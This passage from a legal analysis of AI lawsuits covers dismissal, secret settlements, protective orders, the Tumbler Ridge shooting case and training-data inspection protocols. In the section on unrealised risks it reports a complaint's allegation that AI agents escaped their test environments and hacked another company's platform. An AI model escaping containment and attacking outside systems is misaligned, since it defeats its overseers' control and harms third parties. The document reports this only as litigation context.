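| April 2026 | *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit because of a similar state case | Could continue |
| April 2026 | Anonymous woman's stalking suit against OpenAI | Judge ordered OpenAI to keep a user's account suspended | Temporary order, with a further hearing in May |
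| June 2026 | xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI | Judge dismissed it without allowing another complaint | Ended in the trial court |
| September 2026 | ChatGPT users' suit against Microsoft | Judge refused arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim | Continued in reduced form |

### The case for ending suits early

Early dismissal is easiest to defend when no document could save the plaintiff's claim. If the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers, or a developer owes no legal duty to the victims of its users' crimes, the plaintiff loses no matter what employees wrote in their emails. Without early dismissal, the company would spend millions of dollars searching for irrelevant evidence, or pay to settle a case it should have won. The Supreme Court gave a similar reason for the stricter test in *Twombly*, doubting that judges could control the cost of discovery once it started.

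Goldman also warns that rulings like *Garcia* will attract more suits and could overwhelm the AI industry. Conway allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component of Character.AI. Goldman fears this reasoning could make any supplier of a language model liable for whatever others build with it, and that suppliers would then refuse to let others use their models.

His argument about age checks has held up less well. He wrote that an app can't be defective for lacking them, because the First Amendment prohibits the government from requiring them online. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages, although that decision concerned only sexual material.

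Goldman himself identifies several points on which discovery might have changed the *Garcia* ruling. For example, Google might have shown that it or Character Technologies had dealt with the employees' concerns. But that possibility is a reason to examine the evidence, most of which the companies hold. Early dismissal makes more sense for pure questions of law than for disputes about what a company knew. When a case involves both, a judge can begin with narrow discovery, as Conway did on jurisdiction.

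### Risks that have not yet injured anyone

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a San Francisco state court, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The groups argue in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies know they can't reliably control their systems. They cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

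The groups obtained this evidence without discovery, and few plaintiffs have such frank statements from a defendant about its own product. But the catastrophe the groups fear has not happened. Although human extinction would harm everybody, a federal court would still require each plaintiff to show an injury of its own that had happened or was imminent.

The complaint also describes past incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform. The victims are not plaintiffs. The hacked company could sue over its own losses, but discovery would then focus on that attack and the precautions against it.

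California's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. In 2023 California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a medical association, on the condition that the group had spent the resources on responding to the practice it was challenging and not on the lawsuit itself. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2024, when medical groups challenged the regulation of an abortion drug. This difference probably helps explain why the nonprofits chose a state court.

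The plaintiffs allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. Even if the plaintiffs have standing, they will have to connect each company's conduct to that harm and persuade a judge to halt an industry's main activity. California judges can decline to issue such orders when a case would require them to set complex economic policy, and the companies have good reason to ask them to decline.

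Courts can act before the worst harm occurs when the danger is specific. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco judge that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it to plan further threats. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The danger was to one identifiable person, and the emergency order only had to keep one account suspended.

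State attorneys general are also in a better position than the nonprofits, because consumer protection laws generally let them sue without having been injured themselves. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's October 2026 suit against OpenAI includes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

If the nonprofits' suit reaches discovery, it could uncover evidence that injury cases do not. The suit claims that AI models endanger the whole public, so some of the first documents to request would be records of tests of whether a chatbot can help someone build a weapon.

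## When do companies settle to keep documents from coming out?

A company has the strongest reason to pay for silence when a document would help many other plaintiffs win and they don't yet know about it. Few of the best-known technology settlements fit this description closely. Most came after the company had produced documents, and some came after the public had read extracts.

### What silence is worth

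Suppose a widow sues Tarn for $10 million because her husband died after following its chatbot's medical advice. She has a 40 percent chance of winning, so Tarn's expected loss is $4 million, and defending the case through trial would cost another $2 million. Tarn therefore saves money by settling for anything under $6 million, even if it has no documents to hide.

Now suppose that 200 other people have similar $10 million claims, and that the widow's trial would make public the researcher's memo about the chatbot's dangerous answers. If the publicity raised Tarn's chance of losing each of the other suits by 5 percentage points, it would add $500,000 to the expected cost of each, or $100 million in total. Tarn would then save money by paying the widow any amount less than $106 million to settle.

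In practice Tarn would pay far less. The widow might accept $8 million, and the $100 million figure assumes that settling with her would keep the memo from everyone else. The other plaintiffs can request it too. If there is an 80 percent chance that one of them makes it public anyway, her silence is worth only $20 million to Tarn. A generous payment may also attract new claims, which is one reason companies want to keep the amount secret. Twenty more suits at $6 million each would cost Tarn $120 million.

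### Why one plaintiff accepts and another refuses

Publicity would help the other 200 plaintiffs, but the widow would get no share of what they recover. An offer of $8 million is twice her expected award and comes sooner, without the risk of losing. She may also want to keep her husband's conversations private. Litigation can be hard on plaintiffs. A mother who sued Character.AI told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that the company made her son give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution. She also said it had forced the family into arbitration under a contract that capped its liability at $100.

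The widow's lawyer may see the offer differently. A lawyer who takes a third and has no other clients suing Tarn would earn about $2.7 million from the settlement. But if the lawyer also represents 50 of the other plaintiffs, publishing the memo would add $25 million to their expected awards and about $8.3 million to the lawyer's expected fees. That lawyer would rather go to trial, but the widow decides whether to settle, and the lawyer can't sacrifice her interests to help the other clients. Professional rules in most states also forbid Tarn from buying the lawyer's promise not to bring more cases against it.

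A state attorney general represents future users as well as people already hurt, and may gain politically from exposing a company. This makes states harder to persuade to keep documents secret in a settlement, but some have agreed to do so. Minnesota insisted on making the tobacco companies' files public, while West Virginia left Purdue's under seal, and Meta's 2026 settlement with the states apparently keeps the auditor's reports confidential.

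### Uber settled before the family sued

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with her husband and daughter within two weeks, before they filed a lawsuit, so they never obtained documents through discovery. The police had released video from the car before the settlement.

A company with something to hide would settle as early as Uber did. But Uber also faced a strong claim from a grieving family amid worldwide publicity, which would have been reason enough to settle early.

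The settlement did not keep the main facts secret. In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings and supporting records. It found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In an industry without such an investigator, a settlement this early could keep much more secret.

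### Character.AI and Google settled during discovery

In January 2026 Character Technologies, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court filings contained no details of the terms and no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The judge dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

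Some discovery had already taken place. An August 2025 court filing attached to Garcia's testimony reports that Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, had produced about 430 documents and that Garcia's lawyers had asked to question him under oath. He produced the documents in the limited discovery on jurisdiction, so they may contain little about safety. Garcia's lawyers had also read her son's last messages, but she had not, because Character Technologies claimed that they were trade secrets.

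The parties were still arguing over jurisdiction in December 2025, according to the timeline in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. They settled a month later, so the settlement probably prevented more disclosure than one on the eve of trial would have.

That doesn't prove the aim was to prevent disclosure. Character Technologies was probably short of money. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its announcement mentions "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

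Google could easily have afforded a trial, so cost is a weaker explanation for its decision to settle, but it had other reasons. The suit was over the death of a 14-year-old, and an appeals court might have confirmed that a company can be liable for supplying a component of someone else's chatbot. Discovery would also have tested Garcia's claim that Google's own staff had warned about the technology.

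The private settlements did not bind the states. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in the same month, with many of its allegations blacked out, and filed an unredacted complaint in October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports that the complaint cites a March 2025 email to the company's help center, in which a user said a chatbot had told them to throw themselves off a bridge. Horwitz notes that it is unclear how the chats quoted in the complaint came about.

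Garcia's suit also had effects after it ended. Several states began investigating the company after she sued, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), and 40 attorneys general have now intervened in the bankruptcy to protect users' private conversations. Bankruptcy normally pauses private suits against a company, but states can usually keep enforcing their consumer protection laws.

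### Tesla's settlements on the eve of trial

Tesla has often settled suits over its driver-assistance software after discovery, when a trial was close. It settled with the family of Walter Huang, an engineer who died in a 2018 crash, the day before their case was due to go to trial (Associated Press, *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer*, 2024). By then, court documents had cited internal emails in which Tesla executives and engineers admitted to reading email and using their phones while the software was driving, according to Jobs & Hire (2024).

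In 2026 Tesla settled a suit over the death of Genesis Mendoza, whose car hit a parked fire truck while its Autopilot system was on. The judge had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was plausibly misleading and that the family could sue over some of Elon Musk's public statements. Data from the car was already public. Carscoops reports that Autopilot had been running for about 12 minutes and that Mendoza had generally kept contact with the steering wheel.

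Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* argues that "the confidentiality is the point" of such settlements. Tesla's federal safety reports also show that it values secrecy. By Electrek's count, Tesla redacts the crash description in 99.9 percent of them, while General Motors, Ford and Toyota redact almost none.

But Electrek also wrongly says that Tesla lost the one time it didn't settle. Tesla won two California trials over Autopilot crashes in 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025). One lasted almost a month, and Fortune (2023) reports that Tesla argued the driver had been drinking and might not have turned Autopilot on. A company determined to keep its evidence out of court would have settled both cases.

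In August 2025 a Florida jury awarded $243 million over another fatal crash. Weeks later Tesla settled a California suit that was about a month from trial, and more settlements followed. This suggests that Tesla settles mainly because it fears juries. But it settled the Huang case after its two wins and before the Florida loss, so the Florida verdict can't explain that settlement.

Settling with a victim's family has not ended the federal investigation of Tesla's crashes. In 2026 the company settled with the daughter of Johna Story, a pedestrian killed by a car using its Full Self-Driving software. Regulators were still investigating that crash and others in poor visibility, and in March they had moved to the last formal stage before a possible recall, according to The Next Web's *Tesla settles a fatal Full Self-Driving crash lawsuit*.

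### Snap and TikTok avoided the witness stand

Snap settled with the plaintiff in the first Los Angeles social media trial on January 20, 2026. TikTok followed on January 27, hours before jury selection began (Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026)). The settlements came too late to keep documents from the plaintiffs' lawyers. In the parallel federal proceeding, the US District Court for the Northern District of California had told the companies to finish most of their document production by November 2024. The school districts' brief had quoted Snap's and TikTok's internal messages two months before the settlements.

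The settlements kept evidence from the jury. Snap's settlement removed "a tranche of potentially damaging evidence" from the trial, according to Dinzeo's *Snap skirts social media addiction trial in US, for now* (2026). But the settlements covered only one plaintiff, and TikTok remained a defendant in the other injury suits (Associated Press, *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial*, 2026).

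The same thing happened in the autumn, when two teenagers' cases were due to be tried together. TikTok and YouTube settled first, then Meta, then Snap on November 2. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, had been scheduled to testify (Bell 2026, *Snap settles social media addiction lawsuit to avoid trial*).

In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, Bansal (2026) asked several people why the companies keep settling. Sarah Gardner, a child safety campaigner and longtime critic of Snap, thinks Snap feared that a trial would make thousands of internal documents public. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks the companies are worried about juries. They have decent but subtle arguments that their products did not cause a particular plaintiff's illness, and jurors may not sympathize with them.

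These explanations overlap, because documents are most dangerous to a company when a jury will see them. About 2,500 injury suits were pending in January. If each was worth the $6 million that the Los Angeles jury awarded in March, and a bad day of testimony raised the chance of losing each one by one percentage point, the companies' expected losses would rise by $150 million. Settling with one or two teenagers would almost certainly cost much less.

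Eric Goldman was more cautious about the January deals. He told Bloomberg Government that outsiders did not know whether the deals involved any money, and that the companies might simply have wanted to delay or to avoid a particularly sympathetic victim.

### How often secrecy is the reason

There are no good figures on how often companies settle before discovery. Federal court statistics record how a case ended and roughly how far it had gone, but not which documents the parties had exchanged. A settlement reached before anyone sues, like Uber's, doesn't appear in them.

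*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviews lawsuits over AI and other automated systems. It reports that many ended before trial, and that a settlement often followed when court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws. The paper gives no rates, and its cases were chosen to illustrate disputes over evidence, so they can't show what usually happens.

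A company may settle soon after disclosure simply because the evidence has strengthened the plaintiff's case, though the settlement can look like an attempt to hide that evidence. If the memo raises the widow's chance of winning from 40 to 70 percent, the most that Tarn should pay to settle her claim rises from $6 million to $9 million, even if nobody else is suing. A settlement well above the claim's value would be the best sign that a company paid for silence, but outsiders usually can't check because the amount is confidential.

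### What a settlement can keep secret

A confidentiality clause typically stops the plaintiff from revealing the settlement amount and other terms, and sometimes from discussing the case at all. It doesn't remove anything from the public court file or stop other plaintiffs from requesting the same documents. It also normally can't excuse the plaintiff from answering a subpoena.

The protective order usually does more than the clause to keep the documents secret, because it stays in force after the case ends. It commonly requires the plaintiff's lawyers to return or destroy what they received. The San Francisco federal court's model order gives them 60 days to do this, but lets them keep an archive of filings, transcripts and exhibits, even confidential ones. The widow's lawyer could keep a copy of Tarn's memo if it was an exhibit, but would have to return or delete the thousands of documents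 that nobody had used. Tarn must keep its originals for as long as it reasonably expects related suits. The next plaintiff can ask for them but has to go through discovery again, unless the lawyers in the first case negotiated a right to share them.

Some states restrict secret settlements that conceal a danger. A 1990 Florida law bars judges from issuing orders that hide a "public hazard", which includes a product that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. Any part of a settlement that hides such a hazard is unenforceable, and news organizations can challenge it. A Texas court rule from the same year presumes that the public may see certain health and safety documents, even if nobody has filed them with the court. Washington State also limits secrecy about dangerous products. A broader California bill failed in 2022, and Congress has considered federal versions since the 1990s without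 passing one.

The Florida law might apply to a chatbot, but Character Technologies could argue that the danger has passed because it has restricted minors' access to some features. The attorneys general answer that a buyer could reverse those restrictions. The law is also less certain to bind federal judges, and Garcia's case was in federal court.

These laws are hard to enforce because both parties to a settlement may want secrecy, and outsiders often don't know there is anything to challenge. Most confidential settlements never reach a judge. The Federal Judicial Center reported in 2004 that fewer than one in 200 federal civil cases had a sealed settlement agreement in the court file.

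Banning secret settlements would also cost some injured people money. If the widow can't sell her silence, the most Tarn has reason to pay her falls from $106 million to $6 million. But anything above $6 million would be payment for hiding evidence that could help the other 200 plaintiffs win.

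## Who can see the documents once they have been handed over?

After Tarn hands over the memo about its chatbot's dangerous answers, the Oakland man's lawyer and any experts the lawyer hires can read it, but hardly anyone else can. In a suit against a large company, the judge nearly always signs a protective order beforehand, which stops the lawyer from sending the memo to a reporter or a regulator. Without such an order, a party may share what it gets in discovery with anyone.

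### How a company marks its own documents

Judges rarely read the documents before protecting them. They sign a blanket order, usually negotiated by both sides, that covers whatever either side later marks as confidential. Tarn's lawyers stamp the memo when they produce it, and the man's lawyer then has to treat it as confidential. Some orders add a stricter marking for documents that only lawyers may read. In February 2019, Judge Polster let the companies in the opioid litigation put such a marking on any document. According to Reuters, even the mayors whose cities were suing then needed signed permission to read the marked documents.

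The San Francisco federal court's model order forbids indiscriminately marking documents as confidential. But a lawyer who reviews thousands of pages a week for Tarn loses little by marking too many documents, and may be blamed for missing one that should have been marked.

To challenge a marking, the man's lawyer writes to Tarn, identifying the document and explaining the objection. If they can't agree, Tarn has to ask the judge to keep the document confidential and has to justify the request. Tarn therefore has the burden of proof, but only if the lawyer objects.

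Objecting is usually a poor use of that lawyer's time. Suppose Tarn marks 300,000 pages, and the lawyer spends five hours contesting each of 200 documents. Those 1,000 hours would add nothing to the award, because the lawyer can already use all 200 documents in the case. Many injured clients also have bills to pay and can't wait. Ellen Relkin, a New York lawyer who represents such clients, told Reuters that lawyers have to balance public disclosure against a prompt resolution (republished by Claims Journal, 2019).

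Judges also have reasons not to question the confidentiality markings. Jeremy Fogel, a former federal judge who ran the Federal Judicial Center, told Reuters that when lawyers who fight about everything finally agree on something, an overburdened judge is "all too happy to accept that".

For decades, the federal rules required lawyers to file discovery material with the court, where anyone could read it. Rule changes in the 1980s and 1990s let lawyers exchange it privately instead. Companies had pushed for the changes, which also suited court clerks, who were struggling with the volume of paper.

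### Good cause and compelling reasons

Rule 26 lets a judge issue a protective order for "good cause", for example to spare someone undue embarrassment or the loss of a trade secret. The Supreme Court decided in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984) that such orders can be compatible with freedom of speech. Keith Rhinehart, the leader of a small religious group, had sued the newspaper for defamation. The trial judge ordered him to hand over information about the group's donors and members, but barred the newspaper from publishing it.

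The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that order. The newspaper had obtained the information only because court rules entitled it to discovery, and discovery had never been a public part of a trial. The newspaper could still publish the same facts if it learned them another way. Rhinehart's followers said they had received threats, which is a sympathetic reason for wanting privacy, but judges apply the same good-cause test to a company's emails about a defective product.

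Judges need a better reason to keep a document secret once a lawyer has filed it to support an argument about the merits, because the public is entitled to see how courts decide cases. Federal judges in the western states, including California, require "compelling reasons" backed by specific facts. The appeals court for those states explained in *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006) that embarrassment and the risk of further lawsuits aren't enough on their own. Those are probably Tarn's main reasons for hiding the memo.

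The stronger test applies to any motion that is more than tangentially related to the merits. The table shows how the two tests would apply to the memo.

| Where the memo is | What Tarn must show to keep it secret |
|---|---|
| In the plaintiff's lawyer's files, marked confidential | Nothing until somebody objects, then good cause |
| Attached to a routine dispute over what Tarn must produce | Good cause |
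| Attached to a motion for summary judgment | Compelling reasons |
| Shown to the jury | Compelling reasons, and judges are very reluctant to close a courtroom |

California's state courts, where many of the suits against OpenAI are, use a different test. A company needs an "overriding interest" to seal a record, but that requirement doesn't cover records filed with discovery motions.

A plaintiff's lawyer can make a document harder to hide by quoting it in an argument about whether the company was negligent. The school districts' lawyers did this with Meta's research.

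News organizations can ask to join a case for the limited purpose of opening its records, as two did in the opioid litigation. The appeals court reminded Judge Polster that anyone who wants to file under seal must give a "compelling reason". But outsiders first have to suspect that something is worth asking for. In suits over the baldness drug Propecia, Reuters learned what a Brooklyn judge had sealed only because filing mistakes had left parts of some briefs exposed. Reuters then asked the court to unseal the documents, according to Levine and Girion's testimony to a House subcommittee, *The Federal Judiciary in the 21st Century* (2019).

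### How often judges seal safety evidence

In a 1991 article, Arthur Miller, a leading authority on civil procedure, wrote that data on whether court secrecy hid dangers from the public was "completely nonexistent". Opponents of disclosure laws cited the article for years. Reuters began to collect such data in 2017, and Miller later said that its analysis helped fill the gap in the data.

The reporters first used software to classify 90 million court actions in 3.2 million federal civil suits filed between 2006 and 2016. They found that judges had let the parties seal something in at least 65 percent of product liability cases. That figure is hard to interpret because sealing a plaintiff's medical records would count the same as sealing a company's test results.

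Four reporters then spent several months reading the lists of filings in 115 of the largest federal product liability proceedings of the previous 20 years, which combined nearly 250,000 suits. They couldn't read the sealed documents, so they relied on descriptions in open filings and on unredacted passages. They found that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health or safety in about half of the proceedings, and had given no explanation in 85 percent of those. In at least 31 of the 115, judges had sealed entire arguments about the strength of the evidence.

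The reporters decided what was relevant to safety, and they may have missed some evidence because they could count only what somebody had described publicly. The largest cases also may not be typical. The figure for missing explanations is probably the most reliable, since it depends less on guessing what a sealed document contains.

Reuters also reported that hundreds of thousands of people died or suffered serious injuries after judges in a handful of cases sealed evidence about the products, though secrecy did not necessarily cause all of that harm.

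The effect of secrecy is hard to measure even in a single case. In 2014 two expert witnesses asked a judge to unseal documents about the psychiatric side effects of Chantix, a drug that helps people stop smoking, and she refused two days later. In 2016 an advisory panel to the Food and Drug Administration, which had not seen all of those documents, narrowly recommended removing the drug's strongest warning. Pfizer, which makes the drug, said the panel had all the data. A member who voted to remove the warning told Spector, Dowdell and Lesser (2020, *How secrecy in U.S. courts hobbles regulators*) that he didn't know whether the documents would have changed his mind.

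The Federal Judicial Center found that sealed settlements are rare, but its researchers did not count sealed evidence, so court secrecy may be a bigger problem than the finding suggests. In nearly all of the cases they found with sealed settlements, the complaint was public, and the main secret was usually the amount paid.

### Sharing with other plaintiffs and regulators

Some protective orders contain a sharing clause, which lets the plaintiff's lawyer pass confidential documents to lawyers with similar cases if they promise to obey the order too. If an order has no such clause, a later plaintiff can ask the judge in the first case to change it. The federal appeals court for the western states strongly favored such requests in *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), partly because they avoid repeating the same discovery. Tarn would still resist, since sharing makes the next suit against it cheaper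 to bring.

Clauses that allow sharing with regulators seem to be rare. Spector and colleagues looked at the 55 large proceedings in which Reuters had found sealed safety information, and only three had protective orders that specifically allowed such sharing. In 2016, the federal agencies for highway safety and consumer products asked judges and lawyers to include these clauses, but the agencies had no power to require them.

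Jennifer Melton died in 2010 when her Chevrolet stalled and crossed into oncoming traffic. Her parents sued General Motors over its ignition switches, and the judge approved a confidentiality order covering any document that GM marked confidential in good faith. Their lawyer, Lance Cooper, then obtained records showing that a GM engineer had suggested a repair in 2005 that would cost less than a dollar per car.

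The Meltons wanted to warn other drivers. Cooper feared challenging the order could damage their case if regulators then decided the switches weren't defective. GM settled for $5 million in September 2013 and recalled about 600,000 cars five months later. Cooper thought the recall was too small, so he deliberately broke the order and wrote to the highway safety agency. GM eventually recalled 2.6 million cars. The agency's head lawyer at the time said it could have acted sooner if it had seen the evidence.

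Breaking an order can be expensive. David Egilman, an expert witness, gave the *New York Times* confidential records about the antipsychotic drug Zyprexa. Levine and Girion told Congress that the drug's maker, Eli Lilly, threatened to seek criminal sanctions, and that Egilman agreed in 2007 to pay the company $100,000.

An agency can usually get the same documents lawfully, because a protective order in a private suit doesn't stop it from demanding them from the company. In the late 2000s, the Consumer Product Safety Commission was investigating rollovers of the Yamaha Rhino, an off-road vehicle. A father whose daughter had died in a Rhino sent the agency details of more than a dozen lawsuits he had found at a law library. The agency issued a subpoena, and Yamaha sent a hard drive and 62 DVDs containing everything it had handed over in years of litigation, including the protected documents.

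Victor Schwartz, a lawyer who has defended companies, argues that this power makes special access for regulators unnecessary. "The protective order cannot block the government," he told Spector and colleagues. David Friedman, a former official at the highway safety agency, replied that regulators can't demand documents they don't know about. The evidence favors Friedman, because the reporters found no sign in the public filings from the 55 proceedings that any regulator had requested information from the litigation, though an agency could have asked a company directly without the request appearing there.

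### The Tumbler Ridge conversations

In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but the company hadn't told the police. She had opened a second account.

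Seven families of victims sued OpenAI in federal court in California, and 30 students and staff who had witnessed the attack sued in September (Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). By November there were 41 suits, including those from the province and the school district. The plaintiffs allege that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has said the threat didn't meet its threshold for contacting them.

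OpenAI first argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases. On November 18 it asked the judge to dismiss all 41, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI was also trying to keep thousands of Van Rootselaar's messages with ChatGPT secret (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

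When the province sued in September, its attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share those messages (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). OpenAI is also contesting the provincial privacy commissioner's separate demand for documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the conversations entirely sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she applied the compelling-reasons test and found that OpenAI had not met it. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, but the police hadn't asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. The judge called OpenAI's reference to British Columbia's privacy law vague and noted that nobody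 in the province had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more since the sealing requests.

OpenAI's other argument relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that restricts when certain communications services may disclose their users' messages. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the law applied to ChatGPT. An AI developer could still make a better argument in another case, because Corley did not rule that the law never covers chatbots.

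The judge did allow narrow redactions, at the plaintiffs' request, for conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons. The two sides have 14 days to meet about a proposal for filing those conversations under seal. But the judge refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems, and its alleged responses to her requests for violent sexual fantasies are a central issue in the suits.

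Corley set the release for December 8, so nothing had come out under her order by December 5. Most of what the public knew about the conversations came from two articles in the magazine *Mother Jones*. The second, which relied on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had used the words "super cute" to describe an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar made with a 3D printer. The articles helped the plaintiffs because the judge thought sealing everything was especially inappropriate when much of it was already known.

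OpenAI's position was unusually weak because the user was dead, many of her words had leaked, and the government of her province wanted the conversations public. A company would have a better case for protecting the messages of a living user who objected to their release. The reviewers' own messages could show what employees knew in June 2025 and why they didn't call the police, so they may reveal more about OpenAI's safety work than the user's conversations do.

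### The case for secrecy

Some of the documents a company hands over deserve protection. A competitor could copy Tarn's training methods if they became public, and Tarn's users never agreed to have strangers read their medical questions. Judge Kathryn Tanksley, who approved the order in the Melton case, also defended secrecy more generally: "The role of litigation is not to regulate GM." In her view, an agency that wants more information should use its own powers.

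Secrecy also helps plaintiffs get more documents. West Virginia's lawyers accepted it for this reason when they sued Purdue. If Tarn expected every page to become public, it would contest every page, and judges would be less willing to order it to produce sensitive material.

Two copyright cases against OpenAI illustrate this. In one, newspapers wanted 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected OpenAI's privacy objection, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she relied on both the removal of identifying details and the protective order. Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* reports that in the other case, a judge ordered OpenAI in January 2025 to give authors' lawyers a dataset used to train GPT-4, despite the company's security concerns. Both orders would have been harder to defend if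 the lawyers could have published what they received.

This is a good argument for starting a case with a blanket order, but a weaker one for sealing what lawyers later file, because the plaintiff already has the documents by then. It also doesn't justify an order that stops a lawyer from telling a regulator about a danger.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Publishing some safety evidence could be dangerous. Suppose Tarn's staff tried 60 times to get its chatbot to help make a toxin and got useful help nine times. Their report includes the prompts that worked, the chatbot's answers, the experts' scores and a manager's decision to release the product anyway. A judge who followed Corley's approach could seal the prompts and answers but leave the scores and the manager's decision open. The public would learn that Tarn had known of the danger without learning how to exploit it.

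Separating them so neatly may not always be possible. If Tarn hasn't fixed the problem, a would-be attacker could learn which chatbot to try from the figure of nine in 60 alone. The judge may not know which details are dangerous, and the people best placed to explain are Tarn's employees, whose company benefits from secrecy. An independent expert could help, much as Minnesota's special master helped to sort the tobacco documents. The judge could also seal the report until Tarn fixes the chatbot. That wouldn't work for a model that people have already downloaded, because Tarn couldn't repair their copies.

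For these reports, letting a regulator see everything would often be better than either publishing them or keeping them secret. Even if Tarn produced the toxin report in a larger batch, the Oakland man's lawyer would have little reason to file it with the court, so the compelling-reasons test would probably never apply. A clause in the protective order could still let the lawyer send the report to an agency, but the lawyer would normally have to negotiate that clause at the start of discovery, before knowing the report existed.

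## How do courts let plaintiffs examine models, training data, code and chat logs?

Plaintiffs' experts usually examine an AI developer's training data and source code on a computer that the developer controls, under rules called an inspection protocol. A judge has gone further with chat logs, ordering OpenAI to hand over more than 100 million of them. Most of the public orders come from copyright suits, in which newspapers and authors want to know whether a company copied their work. The Oakland man would need different evidence from Tarn, but his experts would probably work under similar rules.

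### Inside the inspection room

In September 2024, authors suing OpenAI agreed to examine its training data at the company's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet or network connection, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). A federal magistrate judge then adopted these rules, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

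The New York Times and other newspapers negotiated a protocol with Microsoft, which they are suing along with OpenAI. It covers the data used for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to people. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. The newspapers name each person who will see the data, at least five business days ahead. Each one signs a confidentiality agreement.
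2. They give five days' notice of an inspection. If an expert wants extra software on the computer, the newspapers supply it at their own expense, normally seven days ahead.
3. On the day, the expert shows government photo identification, signs a log and leaves phones, cameras and drives outside.
4. The expert searches the data on a secured laptop. Microsoft may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying.
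5. The expert types notes on a separate computer. The notes can include statistics, such as the number of matches for a phrase, but not the data itself.
6. To take an extract away, the expert saves it in a folder named "Print Request", with its file name and line numbers. Microsoft has seven business days to hand over a copy or object. If the two sides can't agree, the judge decides.

This protocol forbids sending any data out of Microsoft's premises but doesn't expressly ban an internet connection. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025), which authors and Anthropic drafted for another copyright case, does ban one. It also specifies the computer's software: the programming language Python and four packages for analyzing data and text.

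These rules make inspection slow. An expert who thinks of a new kind of search may wait a week for the software and more than a week for the extract. Microsoft agreed to try to keep the data available around the clock for automated searches, which helps an expert who already knows what to look for.

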